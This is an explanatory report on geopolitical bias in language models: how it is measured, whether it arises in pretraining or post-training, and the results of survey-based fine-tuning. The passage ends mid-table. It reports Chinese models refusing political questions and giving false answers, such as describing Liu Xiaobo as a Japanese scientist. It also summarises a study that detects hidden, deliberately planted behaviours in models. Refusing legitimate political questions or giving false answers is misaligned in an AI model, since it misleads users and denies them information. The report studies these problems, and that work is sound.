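# Can Fine-Tuning on Culturally Balanced Data Reduce the Geopolitical Imprint in Language Models?

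## What the geopolitical imprint is and how it is measured

The geopolitical imprint of a language model is a systematic tilt in its judgements of countries, governments or disputes, linked to where the model or its data came from. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large collections of text. Models from the United States, China, Russia and the Arab countries often describe the same politicians and conflicts differently. One proposed remedy is further training on culturally balanced data, in which several cultures or countries appear in deliberately chosen proportions. Whether this works depends a good deal on what one measures.

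One small example concerns Goguryeo, an ancient kingdom that covered much of what is now North Korea and north-eastern China, and which both Korea and China claim as part of their own history. Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, asked several models which of the two countries its historical legacy belongs to. In both Korean and Chinese, Bllossom, a Korean model, chose Korea, and Qwen1.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, chose China. But Qwen1.5 chose Korea when asked in Japanese and gave no usable answer in English. Bllossom also contradicted its choice of Korea by answering "true" when asked in Korean whether it was true that Goguryeo's legacy belongs to China.

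### How a model is trained

Such differences can enter a model at several points. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous body of text. Each error slightly changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and may well follow a question with more questions.

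Developers then turn the base model into a chat model, which answers users, through further training called post-training. This usually includes supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect example prompts, pair each with the answer the model should give, and adjust the weights to make those answers more probable. Another part is preference training, in which people or other models compare alternative answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate model learns to predict these choices, and developers train the chat model to give answers that the separate model scores highly. The choices reflect the outlook of whoever makes them. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, point out that when most annotators come from rich Western democracies, the training signal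 favours the assumptions of those societies.

Fully retraining a large model takes a lot of computing power, so many studies of balanced data use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the existing weights and trains small added matrices. For a layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights, about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA can add the product of two thin matrices, one 4,096 by 16 and the other 16 by 4,096. Training then changes only about 131,000 numbers, less than 1 per cent of the layer's size. This makes fine-tuning feasible for a university group with a single graphics processor.

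### Evidence that the imprint exists

Asking a model for its political opinions is unreliable because the answers change with the wording of the question, so Buyl, Rogiers and colleague​s (2026) measured political leaning indirectly in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*. In late 2024, they asked 19 models to describe each of 3,991 politically relevant people, including politicians, activists, judges and writers. In a new conversation, they had the same model rate how positively its description portrayed the person on a five-point scale. They repeated this in each of the United Nations' six official languages that the model supported. To compare results across thousands of people, they grouped them by 61 tags, such as support for the European Union or opposition to it.

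The ratings differed by the developer's region. Western models rated people associated with human rights, equality and multiculturalism relatively highly, while Chinese models rated people opposed to the Chinese state particularly low. The gap was clearest between Chinese models prompted in Chinese and American models prompted in English. Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists dominated the list of people the American group rated more favourably. The list for the Chinese group consisted largely of Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

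Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured people with progressive causes more than the other American models did, and xAI's Grok leaned towards national sovereignty and centralised authority. Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan differed most in their support for the United States and Europe against China and Russia. A model's provenance therefore includes its company and data sources as well as its country. Because each model grades its own descriptions, a score mixes how the model writes about a person with how favourably it grades that description. The study identifies no cause, since most makers disclose too little about their training. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, said in an interview with Dolan (2026), in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, that the effects may be relatively small in isolation,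 though De Bie expects them to matter at the scale on which people will use these systems.

Comparing Chinese models in Chinese with American models in English also combines two influences, the maker and the language of the question. To separate them, Kim and Kim distinguish "model bias", a lean that comes from training and persists whatever the language of the question, from "inference bias", a lean that the language itself brings on. They first asked models 70 factual questions about "your country", such as its name or its dialling code, in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English. The language of the question influenced the answers more than the maker did. By human assessment, Qwen1.5 gave answers that fitted the United States to 56 per cent of the English questions and answers that fitted China to only 9 per cent. Meta's Llama 3, an American model, gave answers that fitted China to 53 per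 cent of the Chinese questions.

On four real disputes, a model's maker had relatively more influence on its answers. Besides Goguryeo, the disputes concerned the islets that Koreans call Dokdo and Japanese call Takeshima, the Korean women whom Japan forced into sexual slavery during the Second World War, and the Senkaku or Diaoyu Islands, which both Japan and China claim. Most of the Korean model's answers supported Korea's position on the three disputes that involve Korea, even in other languages. The Chinese model's answers supported China's position less consistently, and the Japanese model's answers showed no clear preference for Japan's. Four disputes and 64 questions are too few to show much about any particular country, but they do show that a test in one language can miss a bias or find one that disappears when the questions are translated.

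A model can also show a tilt by refusing to answer. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, asking each question in 100 separate conversations. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, blocked Wikipedia pages and events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36, Ernie Bot 32 and ChatGLM 10. The American models refused at most 3 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o never refused. Some answers were false. For example, one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

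Pan and Xu considered whether the training text alone could explain the Chinese models' refusals, since decades of censorship have left gaps in what Chinese websites contain. If so, refusals should fall sharply when the same model answers in English. They did fall, but the difference between languages was much smaller than that between Chinese and American models. The gap between the two groups also narrowed on 30 less sensitive topics, which is evidence against the Chinese models being weaker in general. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require such services to uphold "core socialist values", and ChatGLM, which refused least often of the four Chinese models, was released before them. This is consistent with an effect of regulation, but Pan and Xu acknowledge that it cannot prove one, because they observed models at particular moments and could not vary the rules.

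More recent tests point the same way, but not uniformly. In September 2026 the German company Aleph Alpha published results on 967 sensitive topics. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers in 17 to 41 per cent of cases and otherwise repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. However, Ozerov's *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (2026) found that some Chinese models openly criticise their government. Models also differed by origin when Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026), in *We're Cooked!*, asked eight of them to translate recipes into the language of an unnamed "enemy", "aggressor", "coloniser" or "neighbour". The four Chinese models picked similar languages, while Claude and GPT-5 more often asked which language the user meant. But no model defaulted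 to its maker's own language, and when GPT-5 picked a language, its choices were closer to those of the Chinese models than to those of the other American ones. These results may reflect caution about vague requests as much as political loyalty.

*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest reason not to infer a model's geopolitical bias from its developer's country. It covers 109 historical events involving the United States, the United Kingdom, China and the Soviet Union, each with a neutral summary and two national viewpoints. Four models had to say which viewpoint was correct, or that both were equally correct, or that both were wrong or misleading. The table shows how often the models picked each side on US-China events, first with the plain question and then with two added instructions.

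| Model and maker's country | US view, plain question | Chinese view, plain question | US view, told to be unbiased | Chinese view, told to answer as a Chinese patriot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 81.0% | 19.0% | 83.3% | 95.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (US) | 28.6% | 23.8% | 23.8% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (China) | 31.0% | 21.4% | 35.7% | 92.9% |
| GigaChat-Max (Russia) | 71.4% | 14.3% | 66.7% | 100.0% |

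The Russian model gave pro-American answers almost as often as GPT-4o-mini did, and the Chinese model leaned slightly the same way. English-language sources in the training data might account for this, as might the phrasing of the viewpoints, some of which Salnikov and colleagues drafted with language models before revising them. Each percentage rests on 42 answers (14 events asked three times), and the instruction to be "unbiased and free from reliance on stereotypes" changed no model's count of pro-American answers by more than two. When the team attached each country's name to the other country's viewpoint, GPT-4o-mini rejected both positions 43 per cent of the time, up from zero, so its earlier answers evidently depended on both the names and the content. Since asking for fairness changed so little, the obvious next step is to try changing the model's weights.

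### Measuring a tilt between two countries

Percentages of this kind are coarse, because a model that favours one country by a hair and a model that favours it overwhelmingly can pick the same answer every time. A finer measure uses the probabilities that a model computes for every possible next token. When the answer must be "A" or "B", each standing for a country, a researcher can read both probabilities directly and take their log-odds:

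log-odds = ln [ P(country A) / P(country B) ]

A value of 0 means no preference, and a negative value means that the model favours the other country. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) measured an average of +2.91 in China's favour for the chat version of Qwen 2.5, which they trace to post-training. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power 2.91 gives odds of about 18 to 1. If the two answers share all the probability, the answer favouring China has about 95 per cent of it. A score of +1 corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1, and +3 to about 20 to 1.

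A raw score would also pick up habits that have nothing to do with countries, such as a tendency to choose option A. Suppose a model favours China by 2.91, and this tendency shifts the score by 0.5 towards whichever country is option A. China's score is then 3.41 as option A and 2.41 as option B, and the average is 2.91. Bladon and Bent therefore average over both orders. They also ask each question in two forms, which country acted more justifiably and which acted less justifiably. A real preference must reverse the answer between the two forms, so a model that names China both times is reacting to the word "China".

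Their scenarios are invented incidents in which the countries can be swapped. In one, a military aircraft strays over a border and the other state shoots it down. Each country is the intruder in one version and the defender in another, so a model can condemn intruders, or condemn the shooting, without getting a score for or against China. Applying the same standard when the countries swap places is a narrower demand than neutrality. Buyl and colleagues doubt that neutrality has any agreed meaning, and De Bie told Dolan that it "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved". They may be right about real disputes, but one can test whether a model applies the same standard without deciding who owns a disputed island.

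However, the measure has limitations. It compares only the probabilities of the two permitted answers, which may be a small share of the total if the model is likely to refuse. An average near 0 can also hide a strong tilt towards a country against one rival and away from it against another. The score still depends partly on the wording of the prompt. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen 2.5 to answer as neutrally as possible, its score on the "more justifiably" question fell from +3.09 to +1.37, or from odds of about 22 to 1 to about 4 to 1. China kept a clear advantage, but the effect was much larger than the one Salnikov and colleagues got from their instruction.

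### Measuring the distance from a population

Most work on cultural fine-tuning measures something else: how closely a model's answers to a survey question match the spread of answers in a real population. Take a question with a scale from 1 to 10. For each point k on the scale, let F(k) be the share of people who answer k or lower, and G(k) the share of the model's answers that do. These running totals are cumulative distributions. The normalised survey distance adds up the gaps between them and divides by 9, the largest total possible:

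distance = ( |F(1) − G(1)| + |F(2) − G(2)| + … + |F(9) − G(9)| ) / 9

The sum stops at 9 because both totals always reach 100 per cent at 10. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and a distance of 1 means all the people's answers are at one end of the scale and all the model's are at the other.

Suppose half of a population answers 1, half answers 10, and the model always answers 5. From k = 1 to k = 9, the running total for the population stays at 0.5. The model's is 0 up to k = 4 and 1 from k = 5 onwards, so the gap is 0.5 at all nine points. The gaps sum to 4.5, and dividing by nine gives a distance of 0.5. The averages are almost the same, 5.5 for the population and 5 for the model, so comparing them would miss the model's failure to reproduce the split. A model that always answered 1, or always 10, would also score exactly 0.5, because the distance doesn't reflect which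 side of the split the model takes.

Real models behave like the one in the example. Czolgowski and Iyasele asked Bielik, a Polish model, how important God is in life, and told it to answer as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. Among actual respondents who fit that description, 37 per cent chose 10, the highest value. In contrast, 90 per cent of Bielik's answers were 5, and the distance was 0.365.

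A low survey distance is weak evidence about log-odds between countries, and the difference in topics is only part of the reason. A model could reproduce Chinese and American views on religion perfectly and still excuse whatever China does in a border incident. It could also judge every border incident evenly while answering 5 to every survey question. On some questions, matching people's views even conflicts with treating countries evenly, because people tend to think well of their own country. A model that matched one nation's views of its neighbours would have a small survey distance and a marked tilt. Studies of survey distance also often tell the model whom to imitate, whereas the imprint is what it does without such instructions. In tests by Salnikov and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini chose the Chinese view 95 per cent of the time when told to be a "Chinese patriot", but by default it chose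 the American view 81 per cent of the time.

### What "balanced" can mean

Researchers call training data "balanced" in at least three senses, each of which affects a different part of the problem. In the simplest sense, every culture contributes the same amount of data, with as many documents or survey answers from China as from the United States or Nigeria. Equal volume does not guarantee equal coverage. If censorship has removed protests and dissidents from Chinese websites, as Pan and Xu describe, adding more text from those websites gives the omission more weight. Much of the added material will also concern food, family or religion and not mention disputes between states.

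Balance can also mean including opposing accounts of the same dispute, like the paired viewpoints that Salnikov and colleagues wrote for their test. Training on such pairs would target the imprint directly, but someone must still decide which disputes deserve two sides. If a government denies a well-documented event, presenting the denial and the record as equals would teach a model to treat a settled fact as open.

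In preference training, balance usually means recruiting annotators from many countries to choose between answers, in the hope that no single society's taste will prevail. But their choices may concern tone, length or manners far more often than geopolitics. And if the developer pools all the votes, the countries with the most annotators still decide the outcome.

### What would count as success

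A correction succeeds only if it reduces the tilt, moving the log-odds towards 0 and not past it. A model that goes from +2.91 to −2.91 is tilted just as strongly in the opposite direction. More refusals would not count as success either, because a model that declines to discuss China has no visible preference but is less useful on the questions at issue.

The improvement must also appear on questions absent from the training data, because a model can memorise even-handed answers about Taiwan and remain as partial as before about the South China Sea. It must hold in several languages, because Kim and Kim's models readily changed their answers with the language of the question. It must not create a new tilt elsewhere. Fine-tuning can reduce misfit for one group while increasing it for another, and an overall average can hide this, so results have to be broken down by country. Any further training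 can shift a model's answers, whatever the mix of cultures in the data, so attributing the improvement to balanced data requires a comparison with the same model after equally long training on unbalanced data.

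## Seven pairs of base and chat models: where the imprint appears

Fine-tuning on balanced data is a form of post-training, so it matters whether the tilt also arises in post-training or is already present in the base model. This is hard to tell from the chat model alone. Buyl and colleagues point out that a developer's region affects its choice of training text, the languages it supports and its rules for moderating answers, and that these influences are hard to separate from outside. But companies that release a model's weights often publish both the base and chat versions. If a test treats both alike, any difference between them comes from post-training. Bladon and Bent compared seven such pairs and concluded that geopolitical bias originates in post-training, not in pretraining. Their evidence is strong for one model and much weaker for the other six.

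### How the comparison works

Three of the pairs are Western: Mistral 7B from the French company Mistral AI, Llama 3 8B from Meta and Gemma 4 8B from Google. The other four are Chinese: Qwen 2.5 7B from Alibaba, Baichuan 2 7B from Baichuan, Yi 1.5 9B from 01.AI and GLM 4 9B from Zhipu AI. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of weights. Each model is small enough to fit on a single consumer graphics card, and larger models may behave differently.

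Bladon and Bent wrote 79 short scenarios with blanks for two countries. The scenarios cover 13 kinds of incident, including border skirmishes, cyberattacks, trade coercion and espionage. Bladon and Bent filled the blanks with every pair of eight countries: Australia, Canada, China, France, Indonesia, Japan, the United States and Venezuela. They gave each model the scenarios in English, French and Chinese. They used the language model Claude to translate, and acknowledge that its word choices may have affected the comparison between languages.

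A real preference should reverse the answer between the "more justifiably" and "less justifiably" questions, but in many scenarios the answer often stayed the same. Bladon and Bent therefore kept only the 31 scenarios, fewer than half, in which the answer reversed in at least 70 per cent of the 42 combinations of model and language. The choice of cut-off makes little difference to the results. At 50 per cent, 75 scenarios remain and the effects keep their direction. At 90 per cent, 18 remain and the score of Qwen's chat model rises slightly, from +2.91 to +3.05.

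Unlike the base prompts, the chat prompts also opened with a sentence acknowledging that both sides had valid perspectives, which was meant to discourage refusals. When Bladon and Bent removed this sentence from the chat prompts for Qwen and Mistral, or added it to the base prompts, the results changed by roughly 0.3 at most.

### What changed in post-training

In English, Qwen's base model had a log-odds score of −0.15 for China, with a margin of error of 0.19, so it showed no clear preference. The chat model scored +2.91. That is an increase of 3.06, which multiplies the odds by about 21 (e^3.06). The abstract gives the shift as 18-fold, but 18 to 1 is the chat model's odds (e^2.91), not the change from the base model.

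The table gives the English results for all seven families. A positive number means a preference for China. For the last column, the chat models explained their reasoning in one or two sentences before choosing.

| Model | Maker's country | Shift in post-training | Chat model, immediate answer | Chat model, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | France | −2.04 | −2.77 | −3.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | US | −0.7 to −0.8 | −0.96 | −0.52 |
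| Gemma 4 8B | US | −0.7 to −0.8 | −1.01 | −4.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | China | +3.06 | +2.91 | +0.84 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | China | +0.42 | +0.17 | −0.37 |
| GLM 4 9B | China | +1.36 | −0.10 | −2.47 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | China | −0.25 | −0.72 | −0.38 |

Six of the seven families moved towards what Bladon and Bent count as the maker's side. All three Western models became less favourable to China, and three of the four Chinese models became more favourable. The fourth, Yi, became less favourable, but the researchers nearly missed this. They first compared the probabilities of a bare "A" and "B" at the start of the answer, and by that measure Yi seemed to have moved towards China. Yi's chat model often begins its answer with an opening bracket, as in "(A)", so those probabilities were a poor guide to its choice. The shift away from China appeared when the researchers supplied the bracket and read the next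 token.

A model can shift towards China without ending up favouring it. GLM moved a long way, from −1.47 to about zero. Baichuan's +0.17 is too small to distinguish from no preference. Only Qwen ends up clearly favouring China, so the most striking figure in the study applies to one company's product, not to Chinese models in general.

Even Qwen's preference for China depends heavily on which country China is paired against. China scored +4.39 against Japan and +4.34 against the United States, or odds of more than 75 to 1, but only +1.11 against Venezuela and +0.78 against Indonesia. The tilt is therefore as much against rich, Western-aligned countries as it is for China. It is also about as strong on more procedural matters such as airspace and trade (+3.09 on average) as on the most political subjects, which are sovereignty, internal affairs, technology controls and nuclear programmes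 (+3.10). The scenarios leave out Taiwan, Xinjiang, Hong Kong and Tiananmen, where Bladon and Bent expect the preferences of Chinese companies to be strongest.

To check whether the scores came only from training text about real countries, the researchers repeated the test with eight invented ones. Qwen gave its highest score, +0.88, to "Zhaodong", a name chosen to sound Chinese, and its lowest, −1.03, to the English-sounding "Bretherland". Mistral scored Bretherland highest and Zhaodong well below neutral. Neither model can have been trained on text about Zhaodong's foreign policy, so some of the tilt must come from how a name sounds. Correcting a model's facts about particular disputes might not change that part.

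Asking for neutrality reduced Qwen's preference but did not remove it. With the instruction, Qwen kept 44 per cent of its score on the "more justifiably" question and 64 per cent on the "less justifiably" one, where the score went from −3.11 to −1.99. Bladon and Bent write that more than half of the preference survives, which is true of the average of the two questions but not of the "more justifiably" question alone.

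Asking for an explanation made a bigger difference. Qwen's score fell to +0.84, or odds of about 2.3 to 1, and the letters it chose favoured neither side, because it tended to pick B whichever country B stood for. Gemma's and GLM's scores also fell sharply, but this tilted them much further against China. After explaining themselves, six of the seven chat models leaned against China, including three of the four Chinese ones. Someone who reads these models' reasoning could therefore see a tilt of quite a different size from the one in an immediate answer, and a correction that works on one kind of answer may fail on the other.

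### How the language of the prompt matters

Mistral's chat model scored France, its maker's country, at −1.46 in English and +0.45 in French. Bladon and Bent present this as their clearest example of a prompt's language bringing out a preference. But the model gave only 9 per cent of its probability to answering "A" or "B" in English, against 60 per cent in French, so the English score is based on a much smaller share of its likely responses.

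Other chat models besides Mistral, the French one, also favoured France in French. Gemma scored France at +0.57, Yi at +0.39, Baichuan at +0.34 and Llama at +0.27. These figures contradict Bladon and Bent's own statement that no other chat model favoured France in any language. Six of the seven chat models were more favourable to France in French than in English. Mistral stands out for how far it moved, but that distance is uncertain because the share of usable probability in English was low.

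Chinese prompts had less consistent effects on the chat models. Five became more favourable to China, Mistral by as much as 2.64, while Baichuan and Qwen became less favourable, with Qwen dropping from +2.91 to +1.92. For Mistral, the language of the scenario mattered far more than that of the question. Its score for China was −3.02 when both were in English and −0.03 when only the scenario was in Chinese.

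### How well the evidence supports the claim

The title, *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, claims more than the experiment can support. Post-training also consists largely of data, namely example answers and recorded preferences. Bladon and Bent cannot tell which part of post-training caused the shifts, because the companies disclose too little. Human raters may have preferred answers that favoured their own side, but supervised fine-tuning or safety training could have had the same effect.

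The study also cannot show whether the imprint was deliberate or a side effect of training for something else, such as helpfulness. A deliberate aim is plausible in China, given the rules on political content that Pan and Xu describe. But all four Chinese companies work under the same government, and only one of their four chat models clearly favoured China, so legal pressure alone does not explain the difference.

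The pattern across makers rests on only seven model families. If each family were equally likely to move either way, a split at least as uneven as six to one, in either direction, would occur with probability 16/128, or 0.125, which is above the conventional threshold of 0.05. A test that also uses the size of each shift gives 0.032, which is suggestive.

GLM makes the count less secure. Its base model already leaned against China at −1.47, and its scores differed between countries far more than those of any other base model. Post-training reduced these differences in GLM but increased them in every other family. Bladon and Bent suspect that the published "base" model had already learned from instruction-style data. They leave it out of their claim that base models are nearly neutral, but still count GLM among the six families that moved towards the maker's side. Without GLM, the count is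 five out of six, and the same sign test gives a p-value of about 0.22.

"The maker's side" is also a loose description, since the study scores it only by favour towards China. Mistral counts as having moved towards its maker's side because its answers turned against China, although its English answers are harsh on France too. The Western models disfavour China least when its opponent is the United States, which is where one would expect them to disfavour it most if they were biased towards the West or America. The figures fit a general loss of favour towards China better than a shift towards the maker's side.

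The claim that base models start out neutral is harder to test. All the base models except Mistral's gave at least 99 per cent of their probability to "A" or "B", so they followed the format. Mistral's gave them only 0.04 per cent, which makes its score nearly meaningless. But a base model may split its probability evenly either because it has no preference or because it fails to connect its preference with a letter. Given the opening of a news story about a naval clash, a base model might well produce a continuation that blames one country, even if it shows no preference between the two letters.

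Bladon and Bent accept that post-training may sometimes reveal an existing preference instead of creating one. They think the contrast within Qwen suggests that post-training created the preference there. They are probably right about Qwen, since its base model answered in the required format and still showed almost no lean, but the question remains open for the other families.

### Evidence that pretraining contributes

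The same experiment suggests that pretraining produces a small lean that depends on language. In Chinese, all seven base models were more favourable to China than they were in English, by between 0.06 and 0.81. If the language made no difference, the chance of all seven moving the same way would be under 2 per cent. The chat models' shift was only 0.20 larger on average, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero.

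*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026), is a much larger work that supports the same conclusion. It reports six studies of how government-controlled news affects models. The researchers began with CulturaX, a public collection of web text that developers can use for pretraining. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64 per cent, closely matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 per cent. Commercial models had evidently absorbed such material, since, given the first half of a distinctive state-media phrase, they completed it correctly 3 to 10 per cent of the time.

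The team then tested the effect by giving Llama 2 13B, an American model, additional pretraining on state-coordinated news. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to questions in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions were more favourable to the government than the original model's answers nearly 80 per cent of the time. The effect spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems. According to Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), a summary from the public affairs school of one of the researchers, state-scripted news produced more pro-government answers than other Chinese text did, so additional Chinese text alone does not explain the effect.

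This is good evidence that text can create a tilt without human raters or instructions, but weaker evidence about how much of the tilt in a commercial model comes from such text. That is because the documents were added at the end of training and in concentrated form, whereas in ordinary pretraining they would be a small part of a very large mixture.

The remaining studies looked at commercial models. Nine people compared answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English without knowing which language each answer came from, and they rated the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China in 75.3 per cent of comparisons. Waight and colleagues also examined 37 countries, each home to most speakers of one language. Models gave answers more favourable to the government in the local language than in English where the press was less free, but the language made little difference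 where the press was free.

These commercial models had all been through post-training, so comparing their answers across languages cannot by itself show which stage of training was responsible. But post-training does not easily explain the pattern across 37 countries. A developer would have had to make its model more favorable to governments only in languages where the government controls the press, and it is hard to see why anyone would do that on purpose. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the researchers suspect the pattern comes from how the models learn, not from direct manipulation.

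The results contradict each other less than the titles suggest, because they come from different comparisons. Bladon and Bent's strongest finding compares Qwen in English before and after post-training, while the *Nature* team's compares the same model in two languages. A model can acquire a lean towards a government from Chinese-language news in its training data, and later acquire another lean, in any language, from the answers its developer rewards.

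Research on domestic politics also suggests that base models have political leanings before fine-tuning. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) measured the positions of three open models and their training texts on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. The study gave each model 239 political statements, each in 72 versions, and sampled 30 answers per version instead of relying on one choice between two letters. The models' positions correlated strongly with those in the training texts (r = 0.88, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and the relationship was already present in most base models.

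A correlation over eight issues cannot prove that the texts caused the models' positions. The collections of pretraining text also contained very similar positions, so the study could not test whether a different mixture would have produced a different model. It also covers policies in mostly English text rather than judgements of countries. Still, the study shows that a probe with many questions can find political positions in base models, and it suggests that pretraining and fine-tuning can shift a model in the same direction. In OLMo 3, one of the three models, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about 1.8 to 1 in the main pretraining text and by about 6.3 to 1 in the data for supervised fine-tuning.

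### Other comparisons before and after post-training

Two further studies used quite different methods to compare models before and after post-training, and both found large changes. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) asked models open questions about culture, such as what values shape family life, and told each model to choose the place for its answer. Their dataset, CROQ, contains 1,320 questions in 24 languages, though they used only English to compare training stages.

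OLMo's developers publish the intermediate version that exists after supervised fine-tuning but before the rest of post-training, which let the team compare the two stages. The base version of OLMo 2 7B mentioned the United States 97 times, the version after supervised fine-tuning 520 times, and the final model 566 times. The team also calculated how evenly each version spread its mentions, on a scale where 1 means perfectly even. This score fell from 0.84 to 0.63 in supervised fine-tuning and was 0.64 in the final model. The other OLMo models showed the same early jump, mostly towards Japan and the United States. Bladon and Bent lacked this kind of stage-by-stage evidence. It suggests that the imprint comes more from the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning than from people's choices between alternative answers.

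Some of the change may reflect better instruction-following, since the base version of OLMo 3 7B gave no usable place for 608 of the 1,320 questions. The base models also needed a different prompt, with worked examples, but the finished OLMo models still favored a few countries when given that prompt.

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues stress how alike the finished models are, but their counts for China differ by maker. Mentions of China rose after post-training in all three sizes of Qwen 2.5. In the 7B version, which Bladon and Bent tested, they rose from 32 to 310, or from about 3 to about 24 per 100 usable answers. They fell in all five models from Meta, Google and Mistral AI, for example from 85 to 25 in Llama 3.1 8B. The increase in Qwen suggests that Alibaba's post-training made China more prominent in general, though choosing China as an example of family life is not the same as taking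 its side in a border clash. Greater prominence would be consistent with either a side effect or a political aim.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compared the models' internal activity rather than their answers. They trained one model to reproduce the internal activity of another on thousands of ordinary prompts, then measured how much the two still differed on 518 groups of new prompts. A large remaining difference marks a topic that the second model processes in a way that ordinary prompts did not reveal. When a base version of Qwen 2.5 was trained to imitate the chat version, the group on politically sensitive Chinese topics showed the largest difference. For a base and a chat version of Llama 2, the difference for that group was below average.

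This result matters because it covers the kind of subject that Bladon and Bent's scenarios avoid, and it too links the difference to Qwen's post-training. It needs some caution, however. The paper calls the Qwen model a base model in one place and a chat model in another, although its explanation of the result only makes sense for the chat model. The signal was much weaker than for behaviours that the team and other researchers had deliberately planted, and weaker still for DeepSeek. Haselhorst and colleagues also say that their method cannot show whether anyone intended the difference. A new habit of refusing such questions, for instance, might produce it without any change in how the model judges China.

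The evidence indicates that post-training is the main source of Qwen's tilt in English and a likely source of smaller shifts elsewhere. It does not show that base models are neutral, and pretraining also appears to play a real part in how models answer in different languages.

### What each origin implies for a correction

If the tilt comes mainly from post-training, the prospects for balanced data are fairly good. A developer could return to the base model and choose different examples, or continue training the chat model until the preference fades. Qwen's base model is close to neutral on this test, so starting again from it would avoid having to remove a tilt of 2.91. But the developer would also have to rebuild everything else that post-training provides, including the ability to follow instructions. They would then need to measure the tilt again, because if training for helpfulness can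 create a preference between countries as a side effect, perfectly balanced examples about food and family could also shift that preference in either direction.

If the tilt comes from pretraining, a later correction has to work against associations that the model formed from a vast amount of text. It may change the answers to questions like those in the new data but leave the underlying associations intact, and these could reappear in a longer answer or another language. Preference training also can't easily restore events that censorship has removed from the text, because it mostly teaches a model to choose between answers it can already produce. The next base model trained on the same web pages would acquire the same tilt, and its developer would have to repeat the correction.

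The lean in most models probably has both origins, in different proportions, so the same training data may not suit them all. Qwen needs correction in English, where its lean is strongest. If a model's lean comes from state media, training on English examples alone could improve its test score without correcting the lean in the language of that media.

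## Survey-based fine-tuning of a Polish and a Chinese model

One possible correction is to train a model on survey answers from the people it imitates worst. In September 2026, Czolgowski and Iyasele tried this on a Polish model and a Chinese one, training each for less than 15 minutes. The Polish model came closer to the people they had chosen, the Chinese model moved further from most of them, and both fit Chinese people worse than before. The study measured survey distance, so its results are only indirect evidence of how the models judge countries.

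### The personas, the question and the training

The human answers come from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, in which 93,728 people in 64 countries answered the same questions between 2017 and 2022. Czolgowski and Iyasele used the answers from China, the United States and Slovakia. They used Slovakia in place of Poland, which did not take part in that wave. They sorted respondents by country, sex, four age groups and three levels of education. Of the 72 combinations, they kept the 63 with at least ten respondents: 23 Chinese, 23 Slovak and 17 American. They turned each combination into a persona, a short description of a person, such as a Chinese man over 65 with little education, whose answers the model has to give.

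The test was a single question about how important God is in the respondent's life, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (very). The three populations answer very differently. The Chinese average is 2.8, and 52 per cent of Chinese respondents chose 1. The American average is 6.7, with 39 per cent choosing 10 and a smaller cluster at 1. Slovak answers average 6.4 and spread widely over the upper half of the scale. Each model answered 100 times as each persona and never refused.

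The models were Gemma 3 12B from Google, Qwen3 4B from Alibaba and Bielik 11B v3 from SpeakLeash, a Polish open-source group. Only Bielik and Qwen were fine-tuned, because the software that ran Gemma gave no access to Gemma's weights.

A model can seem to fit a persona poorly by chance when that persona has only a dozen real respondents. To guard against this, Czolgowski and Iyasele redrew each persona's respondents at random 1,000 times, recalculated the survey distance each time, and recorded the range containing the middle 95 per cent of the results. For each model, they chose the five personas whose range had the highest lower end, so that the misfit was large even by a cautious estimate. Bielik's five were all American, four of them men. Qwen's five were all Chinese men, four of them aged 50 or over.

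The training examples came from the same groups' answers to questions about politics, economics, social norms and family life. Czolgowski and Iyasele left out every question about religion so that the models could not improve on the test question by memorising it. Each example paired a persona and a question with the most common answer among real people matching that persona. There were 1,180 examples for the American personas (236 each) and 1,003 for the Chinese personas (about 201 each), because the survey asked fewer of the questions in China. After LoRA training, both models answered the question about God again as each of the 63 personas.

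### No advantage at home

Before any fine-tuning, no model fitted its home population best. The table gives the average survey distance for each country's personas.

| Personas | Bielik 11B (Poland) | Gemma 3 12B (US) | Qwen3 4B (China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.173 | 0.199 | 0.436 |
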